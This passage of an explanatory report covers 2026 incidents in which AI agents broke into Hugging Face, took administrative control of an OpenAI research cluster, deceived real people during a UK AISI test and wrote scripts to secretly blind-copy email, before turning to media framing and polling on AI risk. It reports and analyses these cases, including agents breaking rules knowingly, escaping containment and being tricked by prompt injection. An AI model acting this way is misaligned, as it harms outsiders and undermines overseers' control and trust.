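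The agents decided to involve real people while pursuing a goal that AISI had set. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training didn't need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits.

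AISI could have prevented all of this by restricting internet access or by watching the runs as they happened. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and AISI ended the runs within an hour.

Impossible tasks explain only part of this behavior, since some agents did the same even when they had the correct instructions. The main uncertainty is whether the agent knew that it was deceiving real people, and AISI calls the evidence mixed. The problem is more serious if an agent lies to the maintainer knowing that he is real. An agent that believes he is part of the simulation may see nothing wrong with lying to him, and better information might stop it.

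### Email scripts nobody asked for

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed a stranger incident from a month earlier, during the training of an internal research model. A user in the training exercise wanted a document about health and fitness priorities. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* that the software replaced the agent's record of the conversation with a summary to save space. The summary was correct, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle expenses that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address.

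*OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly blind-copy emails. In its reasoning, the agent called the recipient an "attacker", and it carried on even after seeing its real task. It never ran the scripts, and no email went out. OpenAI's automated monitoring found the incident.

This looks more hostile than the break-in at Hugging Face, because spying on someone's email didn't help with the assigned task. But OpenAI thinks the cause may lie in how it trains models to resist prompt injections, such as the hidden text that fooled the bakery's agent, though Hindustan Times quotes the company as saying it is "uncertain." If OpenAI is right, the agent may have been acting out a training exercise about an attacker when it should have been writing about fitness. In that case, nobody chose the agent's goal, and the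 agent probably had no lasting one. One incident isn't enough to tell whether it would do the same for another user. OpenAI is best placed to prevent a repeat, but it would first have to find out what went wrong.

### Why this is neither hostility nor a plain malfunction

At Hugging Face and in the British test, the agents were trying to complete tasks people had given them, using methods those people had not authorized. The security expert Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. A genie in a story may grant a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted, without any ill will.

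The agents' behavior fits a search for something useful better than a wish to hurt people. If they had been hostile, some of them would presumably have done damage for its own sake. One agent at Hugging Face could have deleted or restarted some of the company's servers, but it decided not to because of the risks. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating seems to have abandoned the attack when it found no connection between Hugging Face and the test, though it may have just reached the end of its run. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This doesn't make the agents safe, because an agent indifferent to other people's property can do as much damage as a hostile one.

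A plain malfunction is different again. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had internet access by mistake and reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, Hindustan Times reports. It then downloaded user data and deleted records. If the model believed this was the company in the exercise, Shah and colleagues would call the result a mistake, because the model lacked a crucial fact. Many of the agents at Hugging Face, by contrast, wrote that the company was outside their task and attacked it anyway. The agents also adapted to obstacles, for example by finding another route when a security check blocked the first, whereas a faulty program usually fails the same way each time.

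These incidents show that agents can knowingly break rules to complete a task, which counts as misalignment. They don't show that agents want to harm people, or that they would break the same rules if they could complete the task honestly. The British test provides some evidence that agents might do the latter, because a few broke the rules even though they had the instructions they needed.

### A warning about control, or a badly run test

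OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. One of the outside investigators writes in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that this warning shot "might be the last one we get". According to Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell emphasizes that the agents also turned on OpenAI and took over a large part of its computer systems. By 19 July, the agents had full administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

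Those who see a warning about loss of control worry most about what more capable agents could do. The agents at Hugging Face divided up the work, learned from each other and got around OpenAI's repairs within days. But they were also careless, deceiving an imaginary scorer while leaving their plans where investigators could read them. A more capable group with the same inclinations might be much harder to detect.

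Others see a badly run test. OpenAI gave unsolvable tasks to agents skilled at breaking into computers, removed some of their safeguards, connected the agents to a shared server and overlooked signs of trouble. According to The Indian Express, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the incidents made them revise some of their earlier views, because companies had applied basic controls less well than they expected and agents had become better at exploiting weak controls. They recommend better alignment and stronger safeguards.

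The Indian Express lists three kinds of evidence that would support the claim that people are losing control of AI: agents pursuing goals of their own, resisting attempts to stop them, or repeatedly breaking through containment controls. Evidence that agents pursue their own goals is weak so far, although the agents at Hugging Face did work for their "collective" at the expense of their own tasks. There is little sign that agents resist being stopped. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, some agents noted that their passwords no longer worked and decided to wait, though one wondered whether it could obtain a new one.

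The third kind of evidence is stronger. OpenAI rebuilt the server without understanding what it was trying to contain, and the agents regained internet access. The company knew far more by 20 September, when another agent left its test environment. Clubic reports that, according to the Californian lawsuit, OpenAI's staff took two more hours to intervene. OpenAI can't blame this failure on surprise, because it followed a widely publicized break-in, but the failure doesn't show whether a well-designed barrier would have held.

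Faulty tests may not be the whole explanation, because similar behaviour has been reported in ordinary products. In August, AISI saw no clear sign of such activity outside testing, but reports of it appeared in late November. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes how Meta's assistant Muse read an employee's private messages without permission, as far as the employee knew. It also reports that two agents from xAI, another AI company, made 31 failed attempts in five days to get into a firm's email, calendar and other accounts, although one owner had told an agent four times not to act on its own. Meta called its cases isolated and attributed several to hallucination, meaning that the system had made things up. The firm that reported xAI's agents sells security for AI agents, so it has a reason to publicize such cases. The Meta and xAI cases are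 much milder than the attack on Hugging Face, but they happened even though the agents had not been given an impossible task.

Bad test design and weak security explain how the agents could break in, and the impossible tasks help explain why they tried. These factors don't fully explain why agents continued after writing that they should not. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Better barriers are urgent whether security or alignment was more to blame, because they also protect against agents whose training has gone wrong. Whether companies should slow the development of more capable systems depends more on how well those barriers work when a company takes them seriously.

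Outside evaluators may provide better evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to let four organizations, including METR, study its internal models and safeguards. OpenAI may still withhold some material to protect security or intellectual property, according to Inc. Russia.

The table applies the four questions to each case.

| Case | Who chose the end? | Who chose the means? | Would the person in charge have stopped it? | Does it recur? | What remains disputed |
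|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | The spies | The spies chose the stages, and Claude chose many of the steps | The spies would not, but Anthropic did when it found out | With users who have similar aims | How autonomous the attack was |
| Anthropic's cases of 2025–26 | Spies, criminals and other users | Users and AI agents | The users would not, but Anthropic did | With users who have similar aims | How common such misuse is |
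| Tajik documents | The attackers | Mostly the agent, on their instructions | The attackers would not | With users who have similar aims | Who the attackers were |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI set the task, and the agents added other aims | The agents | Yes, but OpenAI missed the warnings | Across many tasks and two models | The exact motive, and whether stronger safeguards would have held |
| British test | AISI | The agents | Yes, and AISI did so once it noticed | In nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether the agent knew that the people were real |
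| Email scripts | Nobody | The agent | Yes | Unknown | Why it happened |

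## How news coverage and campaigns frame AI risk

People not involved in the incidents of 2026 learned about them from journalists and campaigners, who had to decide how to present the events. News stories can describe an AI agent that breaks into a company as a criminal, a badly supervised tool or a sign of worse to come, and readers may draw different conclusions from each.

### The four functions of a frame

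*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 1993 definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman, in which a frame can promote a view of what the problem is, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. For example, when a river floods a village, a newspaper does all four if it blames the council for letting developers build on the flood plain, calls this negligent and demands a ban on building there.

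Researchers find frames in thousands of articles by writing a codebook that describes each frame and having coders decide which ones each article contains. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker collected 2,594 articles from eight newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Eleven coders found that 1,588 of them interpreted AI rather than just mentioning it. The codebook had six frames. Coders put stories about AI overpowering humanity under "boon and bane", along with predictions that AI would solve everything, and they put criminal misuse under the negative side of "progress". The codebook therefore separates fears of AI acting alone from fears of misuse, but it groups each with quite different material.

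Because two careful readers can disagree about what an article means, coders also work through some of the same articles independently. Simply counting how often they agree would overstate their reliability, since people who guessed would sometimes agree too. Zai and colleagues used a measure called Brennan and Prediger's kappa, which corrects for this. If $p$ is the share of cases on which coders agree and $k$ is the number of options, then

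$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Zai and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.70 for frames after a test on 110 articles. Kappa measures how much coders agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. For example, if coders choose among six frames and agree 75% of the time, guessing would give about 17% agreement, so kappa is $(0.75 - 0.167)/(1 - 0.167) = 0.70$. That is respectable, but it leaves enough disagreement that small differences between frames mean little.

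Software can process far more articles than people can, but it often misidentifies the speaker and the tone. When Zai and colleagues ran a program on the same newspapers, it attributed 32.8% of the voices in the debate to politicians, while human coders attributed 3.2% to them. An article can name a president without reporting his views on AI. The program also found mostly negative views within the progress frame, where the human coders had found mostly positive ones.

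### What newspapers report about AI

The articles that Zai and colleagues studied end in November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Progress was the most common of the six frames, making up 35.5% of those the human coders found, and ethics was the rarest. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found more caution in a smaller study of 208 articles from three leading American newspapers over roughly the same period. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a product were its developers or sellers.

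The number of articles about AI in those three newspapers rose sharply in 2023, and some coverage became much more alarming. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an opinion piece critical of such stories, mentions a June 2023 *TIME* cover with the words "The End of Humanity". Such memorable covers may not be typical. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspaper coverage in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil in the months before and after ChatGPT's release. The study found reporting more nuanced and critical than researchers had assumed.

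In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) give the best figures on how often the news presents AI as a weapon. They gathered online articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 and used a language model, GPT-4o, to find 12,385 that reported harm from AI. The model then sorted the harms into the seven subject areas of *The AI risk repository*. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each of three of these areas. An article can count in more than one area.

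| Country | Malicious actors and misuse | Social, economic and environmental harm | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 38.6% | 34.5% | 20.5% |
| United Kingdom | 38.0% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| Israel | 34.9% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| India | 34.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% |
| South Africa | 32.5% | 44.6% | 24.2% |
| United States | 31.1% | 37.3% | 20.2% |

Misuse was the most common area of risk in news coverage in four of the six countries. The area that includes loss of control, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", had its highest shares in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%). Even these figures overstate how often the news presented AI as acting on its own, because the area also covers ordinary unreliability. In left-leaning American outlets, articles in this area tended to be about weak safeguards and systems that didn't work well, while right-leaning outlets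 wrote more about extinction and loss of control.

Right-leaning and left-leaning American outlets also blamed different people for misusing AI, so their readers might agree that people misuse it but disagree about whom to stop. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of the articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% of those from left-leaning ones. Stories on the right included accusations that the government was misusing AI to promote left-wing ideas, while those on the left included warnings that AI could spread extremist content and false claims of voter fraud.

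The language model's sorting matched the researchers' own well in a check of 300 harms. The sample is a bigger problem, because Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, and paywalls blocked many of the others. Their categories also record mainly what the problem was, so an article about a chatbot that helps a fraudster counts as misuse whether the writer blames the fraudster or the company that sold him the chatbot. Because they studied only articles about harm, their percentages aren't comparable with those of Zai and colleagues, who also counted good news.

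### "Warning shot", "first felony" and "humans are to blame"

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024. Their paper, *Method, Mind, and Morality*, lists assigning responsibility as one of four difficulties that frames help people manage. It also describes a continuing dispute over whether AI is a passive tool or something closer to a mind.

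Both sides got new material in the summer of 2026. The table below applies Entman's four functions to three phrases from the coverage of AI agents and to two older comparisons. Few articles state all four, so some entries are what a reader would probably infer.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | A worse incident may follow | Capable agents under weak control | It would be reckless to ignore the warning | Stronger safeguards or slower development |
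| First felony | AI systems broke the law | The systems themselves | They did what a person would be punished for | Prosecution, or new criminal law |
| Humans are to blame | Agents do damage | Attackers and careless operators | People are guilty and the machine is not | Better security, and rules for people who use agents |
| Nuclear weapons | A technology could kill on a vast scale | Those who build and control it | The powerful have a duty of restraint | Treaties and inspections |
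| Arms race | A rival may get ahead | The rival's ambition | Falling behind would be irresponsible | Faster development, and limits on what the rival can buy |

OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot." The phrase directs attention to a future disaster, which suits anyone who wants stronger safeguards before then. But people fire warning shots deliberately, at someone else, and OpenAI described itself as one of those being warned even though it had run the test in which the agents got loose. The phrase also implies a forecast, since a shot is a warning only if another may follow. Someone who thinks ordinary security would prevent a repeat could accept the facts of the break-in and still reject the phrase.

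According to The Week, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, said that the AI systems had committed crimes for which a human would be "strongly punished", and that this was "in a sense" AI's first felony. The Week dropped "in a sense" when it put the phrase "first felony" under its headline. The qualifier matters because serious crimes usually require a guilty mind and a defendant whom a court can punish, and a model can't be imprisoned. The security expert Marc Rogers, whom The Week also quotes, noted that a person would be prosecuted for the same hacking and called for a discussion about updating computer security law. An updated law would have to specify who is responsible for an agent's actions, which is unclear when those actions are simply called a felony.

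Il Foglio put "humans are to blame" in its headline, and most of its examples support this. In one, attackers tricked an agent that managed cryptocurrency into sending them about $175,000. In another, a group told an agent that its attack was an authorized security test, and the agent then collected passwords across the victim's network. But it's less obvious which human to blame for Summer Yue's emptied inbox, since she had told her agent to wait for her approval. In a case observed by the security group Unit 42, a model dropped one target and searched for a better one, although no human had told it to.

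"Humans" is also too broad a category to suggest a remedy. The remedy for theft is policing, for careless use it is training, and for releasing an unreliable agent it may be a lawsuit. Il Foglio argues that attacks and accidents with agents are two views of the same phenomenon, because the chain of command breaks down in both. That is a good reason to limit what any agent is allowed to do, but it helps little in assigning blame, since the person at the top of the chain may be a criminal in one case and a victim in another.

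These three phrases often describe different events, so they don't always conflict. Soares was talking about agents that broke the rules during tests, while Il Foglio was writing mainly about spies and thieves. The phrases do conflict when someone applies one of them to all of these events.

### The nuclear comparison and the race

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known warning about AI, a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) mentions a speech to the European Parliament that echoed the statement.

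The statement performs only some of Entman's framing functions. It names a problem, extinction, and implies a moral judgement by calling for it to be a priority. It doesn't give a cause, and the only remedy it offers is to reduce the risk. This vagueness probably helped it attract signatures, because people who feared terrorists using AI and people who feared a system escaping control could both agree to it. It also left governments free to adopt almost any policy or to do nothing.

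The nuclear comparison can lead people to opposite remedies. In a column quoted by The Week, Rafael Behr of *The Guardian* compared AI to nuclear fission, which can be used in power stations or warheads, and wrote that there were now "multiple Manhattan Projects" competing for market share. Someone who thinks of the Cold War treaties will want governments to negotiate. But the original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began partly because scientists feared that Germany would build one first, and someone who thinks of that may want a crash programme instead. As Behr's version suggests, treaties are also harder for AI because private companies with large debts are building the most advanced systems, whereas governments controlled the bomb.

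The race frame implies a clearer course of action. In *International AI Narratives Research*, a talk at the University of Cambridge, Stone (2024) analysed 300,000 words about AI by politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He found that technology companies used the metaphor of a race more consistently than anyone else. The metaphor implies that the contest has already started and that the prize is worth having. It allows for rules to keep the contest fair, but doesn't raise the question of whether to compete. Stone cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told American senators that testing and auditing should take place at "regular checkpoints" while companies raced to be first.

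Campaigners and academics more often spoke of AI in terms of war. Stone argues that this unintentionally helps the companies. Talk of war implies an enemy, and if speakers don't name one, the public settles on a foreign state. People then want a national champion to win the race, a role the companies are willing to take. This is plausible, but comparing how different groups talk cannot show that one group's words changed another's opinions. Stone supports his view of metaphor with experiments that described crime as a beast or a virus, but later studies found that the choice of metaphor had little or no effect.

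Countries in an AI race can also respond by strengthening their defences or seeking a treaty, instead of speeding up development. *The Week* quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former American defence official, who thought the United States might have only nine to twelve months to protect its vital infrastructure from AI attacks. He was worried about China and other rivals, but the same protections would help against criminals or a runaway AI agent. *The Economist*, also quoted in *The Week*, expected a treaty to be difficult to agree because both the United States and China were likely to restrict access to their models.

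### What experiments on frames have found

Experiments can test whether such framing changes opinions. In March 2020, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults, selected to represent the country, whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. Everyone first read a definition of AI. One group also read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read, in a "Pandora's box" text, that AI brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both texts, and a fourth read neither.

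The researchers also varied whether participants saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly robots, two menacing AIs from films (Skynet with a Terminator, and Ultron) or no picture. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the 16 combinations of four texts and four picture conditions.

Support for AI averaged 2.59 on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read the optimistic text and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. Bingaman and colleagues report an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.17 for this difference, where 0.2 already counts as small. People who read neither text averaged 2.50, which was not clearly different from either group. Pictures alone, including images of the Terminator, made no clear difference to support.

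Pictures mattered somewhat in combination with the texts. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening text came with the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, when the optimistic text came with the voice assistants. Each combination had only about 120 people, and the gap between the highest and lowest of 16 groups will usually look large. Still, text and picture matched best in these two combinations, which would be an odd coincidence if pictures had no influence.

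The experiment compared the general effects of hopeful and alarming messages about AI. The alarming text didn't specify whether people or machines would end humanity, so the experiment can't show whether describing AI as a weapon affects people differently from describing it as an agent. Participants read only a sentence or two, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and answered immediately. Repeated news coverage might have a larger effect, or people might forget what they read by the next day.

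Some critics of extinction warnings expect them to distract the public from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments published in *PNAS* in 2025. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about those risks without reducing concern about present harms. Such experiments can't show whether newspapers or parliaments have time for both subjects.

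Campaigners want to know which message will get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three each on children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition.

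The simplest way to score a message in such a test is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the times they picked it as worst, and divide by the times they saw it. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so one picked as best 700 times and as worst 1,050 times would score $(700 - 1{,}050)/3{,}500 = -0.1$.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. The only theme plainly about weapons, weapons of mass destruction, did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk, the theme about human extinction, came last. According to the abstract, it came last "across all demographics", but in the paper's results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

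A forced choice like this ranks messages against each other but doesn't show how persuasive each one is. The test had no comparison group that read nothing, and it didn't record whether anyone signed a petition, so the least popular message might still persuade many people and the most popular might persuade nobody. The results also depend on wording. A single message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. With only three messages per theme, better writing might have improved the result for existential risk too.

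Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organizations that want to mobilize the public on AI, offer several explanations for the low score. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond little to dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that these explanations apply to AI. On the last point, it says that the 1983 television film *The Day After* alarmed Americans about nuclear war because many viewers remembered bombed cities. If so, warnings about AI should become more convincing once people have seen AI cause harm.

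### Focus groups after Hugging Face

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the messaging firm held with conservative and liberal men and women in late July and August 2026, about nine months after that survey. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to a script to show researchers which lines they like.

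In July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August, the details of the break-in at Hugging Face had become public, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of it. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the story had a "sizable persuasive effect", and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched.

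The August participants also brought up science fiction, including *2001*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. The new script had used the words "science fiction" and "Hollywood", which Engagious says may explain the references. The films could have given people the wrong idea of what happened, since the agents at Hugging Face, unlike Skynet, were not defending themselves. The script combined warnings about people causing catastrophes with AI, people using it to gain power over others, and AI as a threat "all-by-itself".

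The story also does not seem to have been necessary to win support for regulation. In July, participants already favoured six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some conservative men objected that US regulation would not bind China, but this concern about a race led most of them to support a binding international agreement.

The August results fit the prediction that a real event makes warnings more believable, but they can't show how much the incident changed opinion among Americans. The groups met weeks apart and heard different scripts. Besides adding Hugging Face, Engagious had replaced the argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is "dehumanizing". Participants might also have seen other news about AI in the meantime, and no comparison group heard the old script in August. Focus group participants also hear one another, so one horrified person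 can influence the others. The firm's summary doesn't give the size of the groups.

Small groups would be a problem even without these complications. Suppose each round had 20 people, and 8 of them found catastrophe plausible in July and 12 in August, an apparent rise of 20 percentage points. Even if both groups had been random samples of the population, the margin of error would be about 30 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 50. To detect a rise from 50% to 55% reliably, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group.

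Focus groups can show how people talk about a subject and which words they misunderstand. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research on how to explain bias in AI. Six discussion groups totaling 36 people explored how participants used the proposed explanations in conversation. To measure effects, the researchers randomly assigned 7,867 American adults to receive different messages or none, then compared their answers. Someone could test the Hugging Face story the same way, by giving one random group an account of the break-in, another the executives' warnings, and a third nothing.

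## Whether people fear human misuse or AI acting alone

Two American polls asked about both fears in September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people which concerned them more. Humans using AI to harm humanity was the greater concern for 52%, and autonomous AI agents harming humanity was the greater concern for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. About a week earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults conducted with YouGov, found that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

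Misuse ranked first in both polls, although the break-in at Hugging Face had recently put runaway agents in the news. Only a third of Americans chose agents in one poll, while most worried about them in the other. These results are compatible because the questions were different.

### What a forced choice hides

Quinnipiac asked a forced-choice question, so respondents had to pick one option instead of rating each. As in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, the answers give only a ranking. They also don't show who fears both misuse and AI acting alone. Someone who is terrified of AI agents but slightly more terrified of criminals counts only as fearing misuse.

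The table shows two invented groups of 100 people who would give the same answers to a forced choice, assuming that anyone with neither fear declines to choose.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fear both, but misuse more | 40 | 0 |
| Fear both, but agents more | 28 | 0 |
| Fear only misuse | 12 | 52 |
| Fear only agents | 5 | 33 |
| Fear neither | 15 | 15 |
| Forced choice: misuse / agents | 52 / 33 | 52 / 33 |
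| Asked separately: misuse / agents | 80 / 73 | 52 / 33 |

In group A, 73 people fear AI acting alone, compared with only 33 in group B. A politician who promised to deal only with misuse would ignore this fear.

Americans are probably more like group A. The CBS result suggests this because if more than half of people worry about each danger, some must worry about both. The smallest possible overlap is the sum of the two shares minus 100%. For example, if 70% worried about misuse and 60% about agents, at least 30% would worry about both.

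On another question in the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 33% had put agents first and about 14% had chosen neither option, so at least a quarter of the sample must have put misuse first and also been concerned about survival. The wording left open how AI would threaten survival, so some of them may have been thinking of a person using AI to kill everyone.

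Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac's School of Computing and Engineering, said the results showed that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The poll shows that more Americans put misuse first, but that doesn't establish how much more it worries them. The 40 people in group A who feared both but put misuse first might find it only slightly worse than AI acting alone.

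When a survey asks about each fear separately, people can say that they worry about everything, so their answers don't show which danger they would want a government to tackle first. To learn both how much people worry about each danger and which they would put first, a pollster could ask the same people to rate each fear and then choose between them.

### How certain the gap is

The gap between the two answers in Quinnipiac's poll was 19 percentage points. A different random sample would have produced a somewhat different gap, and the standard error (SE) measures how much it would typically vary. For two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ from one sample of $n$ people, it is

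$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{n}}$$

This follows from scoring each respondent 1 for choosing misuse, −1 for choosing agents and 0 for anything else. The average score is the gap, $p_1 - p_2$. The squared scores are 1 for everyone who chose either option, so they average $p_1 + p_2$. Subtracting the square of the average score from this gives the variance of the scores, and dividing by $n$ gives the variance of the average score.

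The poll reached 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, so

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.52 + 0.33 - 0.19^2}{1{,}202}} \approx 0.026$$

The gap has a standard error of 2.6 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 5 points, which puts the true gap between roughly 14 and 24 points. Treating the two shares as if they came from separate polls would give a standard error of only 2.0 points, which is too small because each respondent who switches from agents to misuse lowers one share and raises the other.

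The formula assumes a simple random sample. Pollsters usually weight some respondents more than others, for instance when too few young people answer the phone, and this weighting makes the results less certain. The increase in variance is called the design effect. A simple random sample of 1,202 people would have a margin of error of 2.8 points for a share near 50%, but the published margin was 3.5. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) included the design effect in the margin for a telephone survey in May. If it did the same in September, the margin for the gap should grow in the same proportion, to about 6 points, and the true gap is probably between 13 and 25.

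Misuse therefore has a clear lead on this question, and would still have led by 52% to 45% if everyone who gave no opinion had chosen agents. But the margin of error covers only chance in who was sampled, and the wording could matter more. Humans using AI "to do harm to humanity" could mean fraud, propaganda or war, all familiar dangers, while "autonomous AI agents" is a technical term that some respondents may never have heard. Asking about "AI that nobody can switch off" might produce a different gap.

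### Fears in people's own words

The questions in both September polls named the dangers. Civiqs, an online polling company, instead asked people to describe in their own words how AI was unsafe, and collected 4,565 answers between April and August 2025. Its *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) sorts the answers into 11 groups, the largest of which are shown below.

| Main reason for calling AI unsafe | Share |
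|---|---|
| Misinformation, mistakes and false output | 21% |
| Malicious use by bad actors | 14% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Lost jobs and other social or economic effects | 9% |
| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% |
| AI becoming autonomous, or a "Terminator scenario" | 8% |

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, and making one to impersonate somebody is usually misuse. Adding the deepfake group to malicious use gives 22%, compared with 8% for AI becoming autonomous. The "lack of control" group does little to change this comparison, since most of its quoted answers are complaints about companies and regulators. For example, one person asked who was monitoring the experts who wrote the software.

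More answers again put misuse first than autonomous AI, but about 70% put something else first. The most common reason was that AI gets things wrong, which can happen without a criminal or a machine with its own aims. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind would class many such cases as mistakes. Asking people to choose only between misuse and autonomous AI leaves out these worries.

Civiqs put each person in one group, according to the concern they expressed most strongly, so its figures also don't show how many people had both fears. Software sorted the answers and staff reviewed the results. The question assumed that AI was unsafe, and Civiqs left out the few people who said it wasn't or who seemed confused, so the shares describe only people who could name a danger.

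Many of the people who worried about autonomous AI mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet. Hardly anyone mentioned fiction in the British survey by Cave and colleagues, but its respondents were explaining what AI was. A question about danger is more likely to remind someone of a film about killer robots.

Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87% of Americans in a 2025 Gallup survey thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, including 43% who thought it very likely. Such an attack would be misuse by a state. A much larger share expected it than chose misuse in Quinnipiac's poll, but people can expect an attack without fearing it most. Respondents might also have taken "attack" to mean anything from fake news stories to a blackout. Gallup asked only about governments, so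 the survey can't show whether people would have thought an attack by AI alone less likely.

### Questions that leave the cause open

Most polls on AI don't separate the two fears, though their headlines can suggest otherwise. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported on 8 October that 64% of respondents in an Associated Press-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Daily Sabah.

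People might give this answer because they fear runaway agents, because they want a doctor to check a chatbot's advice, or because they want criminals kept away from powerful models. About as many people said the same of protecting workers, and most also wanted the government to limit environmental harm and help the economy grow. Questions about importance let people endorse every goal, so the answers are weak evidence of which one matters most. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who took part, brought up *The Terminator*, but said his main concern was losing his job.

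In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This poll also did not specify the cause of harm, which could be a company selling to terrorists or losing control of its own agents.

Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September, asked about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is true only if it includes the people who saw a moderate risk. Without them, the share falls from 63% to 37%. Someone who expected a dictator to destroy humanity with AI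 might have agreed that "AI will destroy humanity", even though AI is the subject of that sentence.

A forced choice can combine two questions in one. In 2025, Gallup's *AI* reported that 49% of Americans saw AI as the latest in a long line of technologies that people would learn to use to improve their lives. Another 49% thought it was very different from earlier technologies and a threat to humans and society. Respondents could not answer that AI was very different but beneficial, or similar to earlier technologies but dangerous.

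Wording has a similar effect on what people seem to want done. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, and 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. These polls took place within two weeks of each other, so Americans probably hadn't changed their minds but were responding to the difference between a temporary pause and a complete stop.

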